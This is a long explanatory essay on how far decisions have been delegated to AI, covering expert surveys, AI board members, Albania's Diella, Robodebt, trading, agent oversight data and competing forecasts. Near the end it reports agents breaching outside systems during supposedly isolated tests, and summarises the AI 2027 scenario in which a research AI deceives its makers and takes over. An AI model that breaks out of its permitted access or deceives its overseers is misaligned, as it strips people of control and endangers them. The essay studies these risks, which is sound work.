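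The curve also leaves out algorithms. A program that gets the same result with half the computing gives researchers as much as one doubling of hardware, but they can't predict from chip prices when they will find one. A home computer of the 2020s has roughly the power that Moravec thought a human mind required, but without the right program it doesn't have a human mind's abilities.

The extrapolations of computing power also leave out data, as Hanson had suspected. Moravec agreed that intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge and hoped a growing robot industry would pay to gather it. Much of that knowledge came instead from people who wrote on the internet for other reasons, and machines became fluent in language while robots were still clumsy with their hands.

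Computing power also does not determine when people will use a machine that already works. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote by 2019. Suitable computers and video software existed by then, but people still mostly met in person. Both predictions briefly came true in many places in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices, though the computers were much the same as before.

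## A machine on the board by the mid-2020s and people in control by 2035: two surveys

Forecasters can use computing power to estimate when a machine will be built, but not when people will let it make decisions. Two surveys covered decisions more directly. In 2015 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, asked when an AI machine would first sit on a company's board. In 2022 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked whether people would easily be able to control most technology-aided decisions by 2035.

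### When experts expected an AI director

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) gives the results of a survey of executives and experts in information and communications technology. The survey drew 816 responses in March 2015 and covered 21 "tipping points", including the first AI machine on a corporate board of directors. For each, respondents chose a range of dates, from "it has already happened" to more than 20 years away, or answered "never".

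The table compares the AI director with three other tipping points. The middle column is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Tipping point | By 2025 | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI machine on a corporate board | 45.2% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| 10% of global GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9% | 21.7% | 20.4% |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | 19.5% | 5.1% |
| Driverless cars make up 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | 20.8% | 1.0% |

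Of all 21 tipping points, the AI director had the smallest share of people expecting it by 2025 and the largest share answering "never".

The Forum also gave an average expected year of 2026, but it calculated this only from people who thought the event would happen at some point. It considered giving each "never" an arbitrary value, such as 50, but decided that this would be less sound. Counting every "never" as 50 years away would move the average to about 2038. A median avoids the problem because "never" can be ranked after every date. Fewer than half of the respondents expected an AI director by 2025, so the median answer was more than ten years away.

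Public reports of the result mostly left out these doubts. The World Economic Forum (2015) mentioned the 45% but not the 30.5% in its press release. The Lincoln Daily News accurately reported that "nearly half" expected a machine on a board within a decade, though more than half did not.

Respondents had more faith in driverless cars, even though reaching 10% of American cars would take tens of millions of vehicles, while a single company could put a machine on its board. They may have doubted that the law or other directors would allow a machine on a board, but they were not asked for their reasons. They were too confident about the cars, which were nowhere near 10% by the end of 2025.

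### Why directors must be people

In many countries a company cannot legally appoint a program as a director. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Britain requires at least one human director and lets other companies fill some of the remaining seats, but a program is neither a human nor a company. Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023) describes company law in general as static and far behind the technology.

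The rule makes sense because the penalties that directors face would not work on a program. Directors owe their company fiduciary duties, which oblige them to act in its interests and not their own. If they break these duties, a court can make them pay compensation or ban them from running companies. A program has no money to pay compensation with, and a ban would not deter it.

However, the rule only determines who holds the office. Five directors who approve everything a program recommends have let it make their decisions, even though they are human and remain liable for the results. A forecast about board seats would not cover this, or the software that refuses a baker's loan.

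### VITAL and Aiden Insight

In May 2014, ten months before the Forum's survey, the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had added a program called VITAL to its board. The program analysed data about life sciences companies and recommended which ones to invest in.

Accounts of VITAL's powers conflict. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that it would be the sixth member and would vote on investments like the others. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (2024) describes it as a non-voting member with no fiduciary duty. According to Duke University, Hong Kong law did not recognise VITAL as a director, so the firm gave it "observer status". The firm could still have counted VITAL's vote informally, but the human directors would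 have been legally responsible for the decision.

The board also reportedly agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL supported the investment. That would have given the program a veto over every investment, which is more power than an ordinary director has with one vote in six. But VITAL could not make the firm invest, and the directors could presumably have dropped the agreement at any time.

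Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later credited VITAL with saving the fund from bankruptcy. In an article reposted as Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, he said that without it the fund would have put money into "overhyped projects". The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* repeats the story and adds that VITAL assessed more than 50 risk parameters. The claim is hard to check because nobody knows whether the directors would have avoided the same projects without VITAL, or with a simple checklist. The firm also wanted publicity. One of its staff told Business Insider that the goal was to draw attention to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker.

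In the second, more modest case, the Abu Dhabi investment company IHC gave an AI system called Aiden Insight a place on its board as an observer in 2024. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports that Aiden Insight had no vote and no fiduciary duty. It therefore provided decision support, while the human directors kept the power to decide and the responsibility.

Whether the Forum's tipping point had occurred by 2025 depends on what being "on" a board means. If a place at board meetings is enough, VITAL had met the criterion before the survey. If the machine must be a legal director with a valid vote, neither VITAL nor Aiden Insight qualifies, though these two cases don't rule out that another company had appointed one. Two respondents who both knew all about VITAL could therefore reasonably have disagreed, one answering "it has already happened" and the other "never".

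A better question would have been how much influence the machine will have. For example, a forecaster could predict how often the boards of large companies will reject an AI system's recommendation on a major investment. Companies would have to publish the figures, but a falling rejection rate would be better evidence of who decides than a machine's seat on the board.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state's information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

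Rama promised to delegate much more than either company had. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and so make them "100%" free of corruption. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes his later explanation to the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, while Albania is a country of cousins, where it is hard to keep dealings completely fair.

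The people who write a program's instructions and choose its data could still favour their relatives. Reporter.gr noted that the government had given no details about human oversight of Diella or the risk of manipulation. It was therefore unclear who would be responsible if a contract went to the wrong bidder.

A lawsuit gives some idea of who is responsible for Diella in other matters. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government used, says she agreed to appear only as the assistant on e-Albania. Newsit.gr's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* lists the defendants as the cabinet, the prime minister, the information agency and a private company. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd but welcomed a ruling. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue. People had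 clearly not lost control of Diella, since a judge could suspend it.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported in September that investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed Diella for the anti-corruption project. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. These allegations concern people at the agency, not the software's choices. But they show why replacing the official who picks the winning bid with software may not remove corruption if other officials can still decide what information the software receives.

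Diella does not meet the Forum's criterion, because a cabinet is not a corporate board. If Diella did award every tender, it would be a more important case of delegation than VITAL, but Rama's announcement shows only what he intended. A year later, he described Diella more broadly. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he said at the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

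### Whether people will be in control by 2035

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, published in February 2023, reports what 540 technologists, academics, business people, officials and activists expected. In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pew asked them whether designers would, by 2035, build AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives. Among respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

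Many who answered no thought the companies and governments behind these systems would gain little by giving the public control. Andrew Nachison, of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, told Pew Research Center that he expected computers to make more and more mortgage and insurance decisions, most of which no person would review. He said new laws might let applicants see how the software reached its decision, but they would still have no say in it.

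Others doubted that a human with the final say would have much control. Micah Altman, a social scientist at MIT, told Pew Research Center that such a person would mostly see automated analyses and summary scores, and could do little except catch obvious anomalies. Jamais Cascio, of the Institute for the Future, wrote in Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023) that people might choose freely from a menu without noticing that the software had left some options off it. Altman did not think this was all bad, because algorithms often do better than the bureaucracies they replace, at least in ways that are easy to measure, and auditors can rerun an algorithm's decision but not an official's.

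People may also choose not to use the control they have. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that anyone can override a search engine's default settings but hardly anyone does.

On the other side, Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, expected governments to pass laws requiring human oversight and to shut down systems that fell short. The European Union adopted a law with such requirements in 2024, but his forecast also depends on regulators enforcing them. Robert Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, relied on the market, arguing that people would be able to override most automated decisions and that nobody would buy a system that failed to improve people's lives. That argument suits a navigation app, whose user can switch to another one, better than lending software, which the bank buys but applicants have to live with. The bank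 may have little reason to change its software if the applicants who leave are those it has already refused.

Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, separated routine decisions from difficult, unique ones, much as Simon had in 1960. He told Pew Research Center that people would hand over the routine ones, such as whether a car needs a mechanic. They would never hand over a decision like going to war, because it would be harder to justify and would put the responsible individuals in jeopardy. An anonymous software architect quoted by Elon University (2023) said developers are reluctant to let their programs decide because they cannot insure against the liability.

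But responsibility can also encourage people to delegate. Leiska Evanson, a futurist, thought many would enjoy "guilt-free decision-making" and blame the machine when things went wrong. Johnson and Kobler had worried about the same temptation in 1962. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether blaming the machine protects people. A loan officer has a reason to check the software if a court will hold him liable whatever it recommended. But if following the software protects him and overruling it exposes him to liability, he will learn to sign off on what it recommends.

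### Control by existing institutions

Some respondents who expected people to lack control did not expect machines to have it. Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought AI systems were less likely to take control than to be "taken control of from the start by already existing power structures". He added that most people are not in charge of important decisions now and rarely have been. Ben Waber, who runs a company that analyses behaviour at work, gave the example of credit ratings. He said the people affected by the ratings have had little influence over them for decades, while leaders of the organisations involved decide how the ratings work.

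This view fits the cases from the first survey fairly well. The partners at Deep Knowledge Ventures decided how much weight to give VITAL's output, and Albania's government chose what to call Diella.

Lunenfeld and Waber give good reasons to think that powerful people will direct AI systems at first, but not that they will always be able to. An institution that controls its software in 2022 may depend on it too heavily to change it in 2035, like the bank that has let its loan officers go, and its leaders would then have the same problem as everyone else.

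### What the 56% can tell us

Pew and Elon emailed more than 10,000 people, who could pass the invitation on to others, and received 540 answers, a response rate of at most about 5%. The respondents chose to take part, and Pew warns that the results do not represent anyone else. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 4 percentage points, and the majority for "no" would have looked fairly secure.

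Suppose that only 45% of the 10,000 would have answered no, and that nobody passed the invitation on. If 6.7% of those who would have answered no replied, compared with 4.3% of those who would have answered yes, the result would still be 56% no and 44% yes. So the survey could have produced this result even if most of the 10,000 were optimists, as long as worried people were about one and a half times as likely to reply, which is quite plausible for a survey about losing control.

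A larger problem with the wording is that it combines several questions. Mark Crowley, a computer engineer at the University of Waterloo, split it in two. He thought AI could help with most kinds of decisions by 2035 and that designers could give people meaningful control, but he was not at all confident that they would. Peter Levine, of Tufts University, distinguished three kinds of agency: choosing among the options in a shop, shaping a life around one's own principles, and deciding things together as a group. He expected AI to help with shopping, because that is good for sales, and to threaten the other two.

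Even people who agree about the future could answer differently. Suppose they all expect banks in 2035 to use software that a manager can easily overrule but a loan applicant cannot. They would answer yes if they were thinking of the manager and no if they were thinking of the applicant. Someone who expected the manager never to use her power might also answer yes, because the question is only about what the design allows. Anyone who expected people to control 45% of their technology-aided decisions would have to answer no, as would anyone who expected them to control none.

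Pew also described the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that systems will allow easy control, although the option they chose was worded only as a prediction. Some may have been stating a wish. Nobody defined how to count the decisions or what qualifies as easy, so people will probably still disagree in 2035 about which answer was right.

In July 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future centre asked Americans a narrower question, how AI would affect people's skills in making decisions and solving problems by 2035. The public was more negative than experts had been six months earlier. These answers are still opinions about the future, but researchers can test those skills now and again in 2035.

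## How many decisions had been handed to machines by 2026

By 2026 machines were making an enormous number of decisions, but nobody was counting them. A total would mean little, because trading software may make thousands of decisions while a minister makes one. It is more useful to ask, in a particular area, who can overrule the machine, how often they do, and whether anyone can undo the result.

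| Area | What the machine decides | Who can overrule it | How often people do | Can people reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities trading | When to trade, how much and at what price | The firm, the exchange and regulators | Unknown, but trades are too fast for people to review one by one | Exchanges can cancel some trades soon afterwards |
| Public benefits (Australia's Robodebt) | Whether a person owes money, and how much | Officials, tribunals and courts | No reliable overall rate | The government repaid the money years later |
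| Company work by AI agents | Steps in a task, such as which code to change | The user or the employer | Experienced users of one coding agent interrupt it in about 9% of turns | Usually |
| Military targeting support | Whom or what to suggest as a target | The officers who approve strikes | Unknown | Officers can drop a suggestion but cannot undo a strike |

### Securities trading

People at a trading firm choose a strategy and set limits. Software then decides when to buy or sell, often within thousandths of a second.

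High-frequency trading, in which computers rapidly place and cancel huge numbers of orders, accounted for just over half of US share trading and 24% to 43% of Europe's, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*. The European figure comes from a study of 100 stocks in May 2013 by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator. It is a range because ESMA's methods gave different results, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). Machines therefore already made a large share of trading decisions more than ten years ago, but these figures don't show the current share.

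On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. It began when an investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the stock market. The investor could have managed the sale personally but instead used a program that sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

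That rule works badly in a panic. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If other firms' computers then start passing contracts rapidly among themselves and the volume jumps to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyers have arrived. (These volumes are invented.)

At about 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's own software stopped trading for five seconds, and futures prices then began to recover. A machine made this correction too, because people were too slow. But most of the worst trades in individual shares came after the pause, between about 2:45 and 3:00 p.m. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. According to the SEC, the American stock market regulator, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% above or below the shares' values moments before.

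That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40, according to the SEC. If a share's last price before then was $40, someone who sold it for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many trades at badly depressed prices stood.

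Regulators now concentrate on controls that apply before an order reaches the market. Markets Media reports that ESMA has issued a non-binding briefing on these controls and on how firms test their software and use AI.

A firm can switch off its trading software at any time, so it has delegated trading decisions without losing control of them. But a high-frequency firm that went back to human traders would lose its business to faster rivals, as would a bank that relied on human loan officers while its competitors answered applications in seconds.

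### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, widely known as Robodebt, to decide whether people had claimed too much in benefits. The system, which used nothing that most people would now call AI, took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the agency demanded money.

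In an example with invented amounts, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The system averages her yearly income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight and treats her as having failed to report A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100, she appears to owe A$200 for each of those fortnights, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing.

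Before automation, an officer looked into each discrepancy. Automation removed most of that work, and the agency went from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week. People who received a letter had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five recipients owed nothing. The true share was probably higher, since people who had lost their payslips might pay anyway.

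Officials could have overruled the system at any time. Tribunal members rejected individual debts from 2017 onwards. An appeal might have produced a public ruling against the whole method, but the department did not appeal and kept sending letters. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. The following year it announced about A$721 million in refunds. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

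The government could always stop Robodebt, and eventually did, but the people who got the letters had very little control. This fits Lunenfeld's prediction that existing institutions would control AI systems from the start, although the system was much simpler than anything he had in mind. Robodebt also shows that people may hand a decision to a machine that decides worse than they would, if the machine is cheap enough.

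### Company work by AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out several steps of a task by itself, such as finding a fault in a program, rewriting the code and testing it. Unlike Robodebt, it can therefore make choices that nobody wrote down in advance.

In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026. The share had risen from 18% in eight months, according to figures published in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The survey measures whether firms use AI, not whether they let it make decisions, so a florist who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as a bank that lets software refuse loans.

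*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, asked about agents. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their organisation had moved beyond trials and was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

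An organisation needs agents in only one department to count towards the 40%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) gives much lower shares for particular departments, with 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. The companies that build AI have delegated far more of their own programming. The 1,719 respondents were also describing their own employers, and may have understood "scaling" differently.

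In the same survey, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year rose to 39%. If people can be this wrong about their own organisations over one year, their predictions for 20 years ahead deserve little trust.

The best figures on how often people overrule agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's own products. Its programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user to approve each action. New users turn off all these requests in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

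Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, beginners check every step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That explanation is plausible, though not every interruption overrules a decision. People supplied missing information or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

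If users rarely correct the agent, it may usually be right, or they may have stopped checking its work. To find out which, a company could plant mistakes in the agent's work and count how many the users catch. A bank could test its loan officers the same way.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the actions, sometimes without information about what happened afterwards. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%). Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually go back to an earlier version of the code, so the irreversible share may be higher in medicine or finance.

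A shop in San Francisco is an example of wider delegation. Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the goods, set the prices, interviewed applicants and hired staff. After five months, Luna had $61,186 left, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026).

In August 2026 the company announced that Luna had fired an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but then lost track of it for months. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs told Luna to look up its policies and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs had delegated the choice of candles and books to Luna, but the dismissal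 was closer to decision support, since people had raised the question and could have rejected Luna's recommendation.

### Military targeting support

Armies use software to sort through surveillance data and suggest targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an air strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

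The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or its records.

If the officers' account is accurate, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about five working weeks, and about 3,700 of those names would have been mistakes. An intelligence officer with 20 seconds for each name has largely let the machine's choice replace his own, like the loan officer who signs whatever appears on his screen. Sloman may be right that people will keep the decision to go to war, but that evidently doesn't mean they will also keep the thousands of smaller decisions about whom to attack.

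American policy requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify a minimum time for an officer to review the software's suggestions, or how often the officer should reject them. An army can stop using the software at any time, so it has only delegated these decisions, but it cannot reverse a strike that has already killed someone.

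### Decisions in private life

People also let AI make decisions that no organisation has delegated. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that did not fit their values.

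To protect users' privacy, AI models, rather than people, read the conversations. One model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a generous standard because "mild" passes even if the human chose "moderate".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret. They found actions that went against the user's values in 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600, and false beliefs that the user had adopted in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never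 return to say so.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages almost word for word. Claude also supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait. Some later regretted sending the messages, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

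Following advice does not necessarily disempower anyone. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars, but still gets where she wants to go. Someone who lets Claude write her love letters can also write the next one herself. More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to others. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore encourage such dependence without intending to.

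Risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among those that users rated. The researchers could not tell whether the model, the users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

### Agents that acted without permission

According to the research organisation METR, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

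In these incidents, the agents made choices that nobody had given them permission to make, so the incidents were not delegation. A bank that lets software approve loans has delegated badly if the software approves bad ones, but if the software breaks into another bank's computers, it is making a decision the bank never handed over. Surveys of what companies delegate cannot measure the risk of such unauthorized decisions.

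People found out what the agents had done and contained them, and OpenAI paused some of its training, so the incidents were not a lasting loss of control either. But they weaken the reassuring argument that machines will have only the powers people choose to give them.

### Laws that require a person to decide

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 permits such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law allows them, or the person explicitly agrees. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. For example, a loan applicant could use this right if a bank's software alone rejected the application.

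In December 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder for a bank to avoid the article by having an officer sign each refusal, which the word "solely" seems to allow. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies design high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, benefit claims or job candidates. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. These requirements were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The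 Act does not apply to military systems.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

The law also covers employers who rely "primarily" on such a system. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that a person must then corroborate the output, using either the information behind it or other evidence such as personnel records. If that person can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied on the system and whom to contact about it.

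National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as a chronic absentee when her file shows that she was on protected leave. The employer cannot use that result to fire her. A conscientious reviewer would easily catch this mistake. It is less clear what happens when a system ranks 500 workers by a productivity score that nobody can check by hand, or when an employer claims that the score was only one of several factors.

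The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one software tool for managing people, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Most of what these tools do, such as assigning shifts or measuring output, falls outside the California rule unless it leads to discipline or dismissal.

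### Whether delegation becomes irreversible

In each of the four areas, people could still withdraw the machine's permission in 2026. Researchers disagree about whether that will last.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden takeover. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, organisations that replace people will outcompete those that don't, and will then have less reason to care what people want. Companies that grow rich this way can also use their money to influence laws, so that people lose political as well as economic power.

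This resembles the drift argument that Joy quoted, but here competition gives people a reason to keep handing over decisions even if they see the danger. The handover could happen without a machine seeking power or any single breakthrough.

Some governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they need less tax from their citizens and often give them less say. But Norway has both oil and a healthy democracy, so countries may keep their political institutions if these were strong before they had oil money.

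The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human direction. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they object to treating AI as something like "a separate species".

*AI as Normal Technology* bases its forecast on slow adoption. Narayanan's slides on the paper start with a method such as a language model, followed by products that use it, early users, and finally organisations that change how they work. Each stage takes time, and a better model speeds up only the first. Electric motors did little for factories for decades, until owners rebuilt the factories around them. Courts, regulators and insurers also slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. According to Aalborg University's summary, the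 paper concludes that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions can maintain human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control a system without approving its every action. Companies can limit what it has access to, audit it, and install automatic cut-offs, such as the five-second pause in futures trading during the flash crash.

Current figures on adoption fit their account fairly well. Few organisations have moved agents beyond trials in any given department, and Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's profits, about the same as in 2025. A McKinsey partner says in the report that the main limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb. Anthropic similarly concludes that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. But large organisations' use of agents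 rose by 13 percentage points in one year, and software is much quicker to install than a factory full of motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct problems, and that a company whose AI makes bad decisions will lose customers or face lawsuits. Like Burck's argument from 1964, this reply explains why companies would avoid bad machines, but not why they would avoid good ones that leave people with less influence.

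Kulveit and colleagues can answer that slow change offers no protection if every small step goes in the same direction. The courts and regulators that are supposed to keep control are also made up of people, and governments that no longer depended on those people could replace or ignore them. But this reply assumes that nothing seriously interrupts the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that gradual scenarios share. Mass unemployment or a scandal on the scale of Robodebt might turn voters against AI while their votes still mattered.

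Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people who work with AI outcompete people who work alone. If those who work with AI mostly pass on what it produces, human values could lose influence over important work even though these people keep their jobs, so employment figures would not show the change.

New models do little to settle the dispute. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who found it disappointing became interested in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two called this strange and suggested that these readers might not have understood the thesis, which is about how society adopts a technology, not how impressive one model is. An impressive model would therefore not refute the thesis either. A critic's essay, *AI is not normal technology*, attributes Narayanan and Kapoor's popularity mainly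 to people wanting them to be right, but that doesn't affect whether they are right.

Better evidence would come from organisations that try to take decisions back. Australia could stop Robodebt fairly easily because it still had officials who knew how to assess a claim. A bank that had let its loan officers go would find it much harder to return to human decisions. If such banks sometimes do it anyway, because a court orders them to or their customers insist, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in existing institutions will look justified. If they can't afford to, the gradual account will be much more convincing, even if every bank still has a human board and a switch that turns the software off.

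## AI 2027 and the trends behind the shortest forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change organisations over decades. In April 2025, five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which people could lose control of AI in less than three years. In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system to help build the next. The forecasters have since moved their dates several times, sometimes earlier and sometimes later.

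### From automated coding to lost decisions

The first part of the story has four steps:

1. In early 2026, AI agents do so much of OpenBrain's programming that the company improves its algorithms about 50% faster than it would without them.
2. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a system that programs better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, and its algorithms improve about four times as fast.
3. By September 2027, a newer system is better than any person at AI research as a whole, and the company's own researchers struggle to follow its work.
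4. Staff find signs that this system is deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, knowing that a Chinese company is only months behind.

AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps the system running, and the system designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people. The successor gives such good advice that the government and the army come to rely on it, and by 2030 it has killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee goes back to systems that people can monitor more easily. People keep control, but only a very small group of them has much say.

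OpenBrain delegates its research deliberately. At the fourth step it could still withdraw the permission, but the committee fears what the Chinese company would do in the meantime, much as Minsky was said to fear the Soviet Union in 1970. In the race ending, the delegation then becomes an active loss of control. A forecast of AI progress supports the first three steps, but it doesn't show whether the system would deceive its makers or whether the committee would keep it running anyway.

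### How the press read the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a scenario that, by his and his colleagues' account, got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the new scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They knew that specific claims are less likely to come true than vague ones, but thought it useful to work through one possibility closely.

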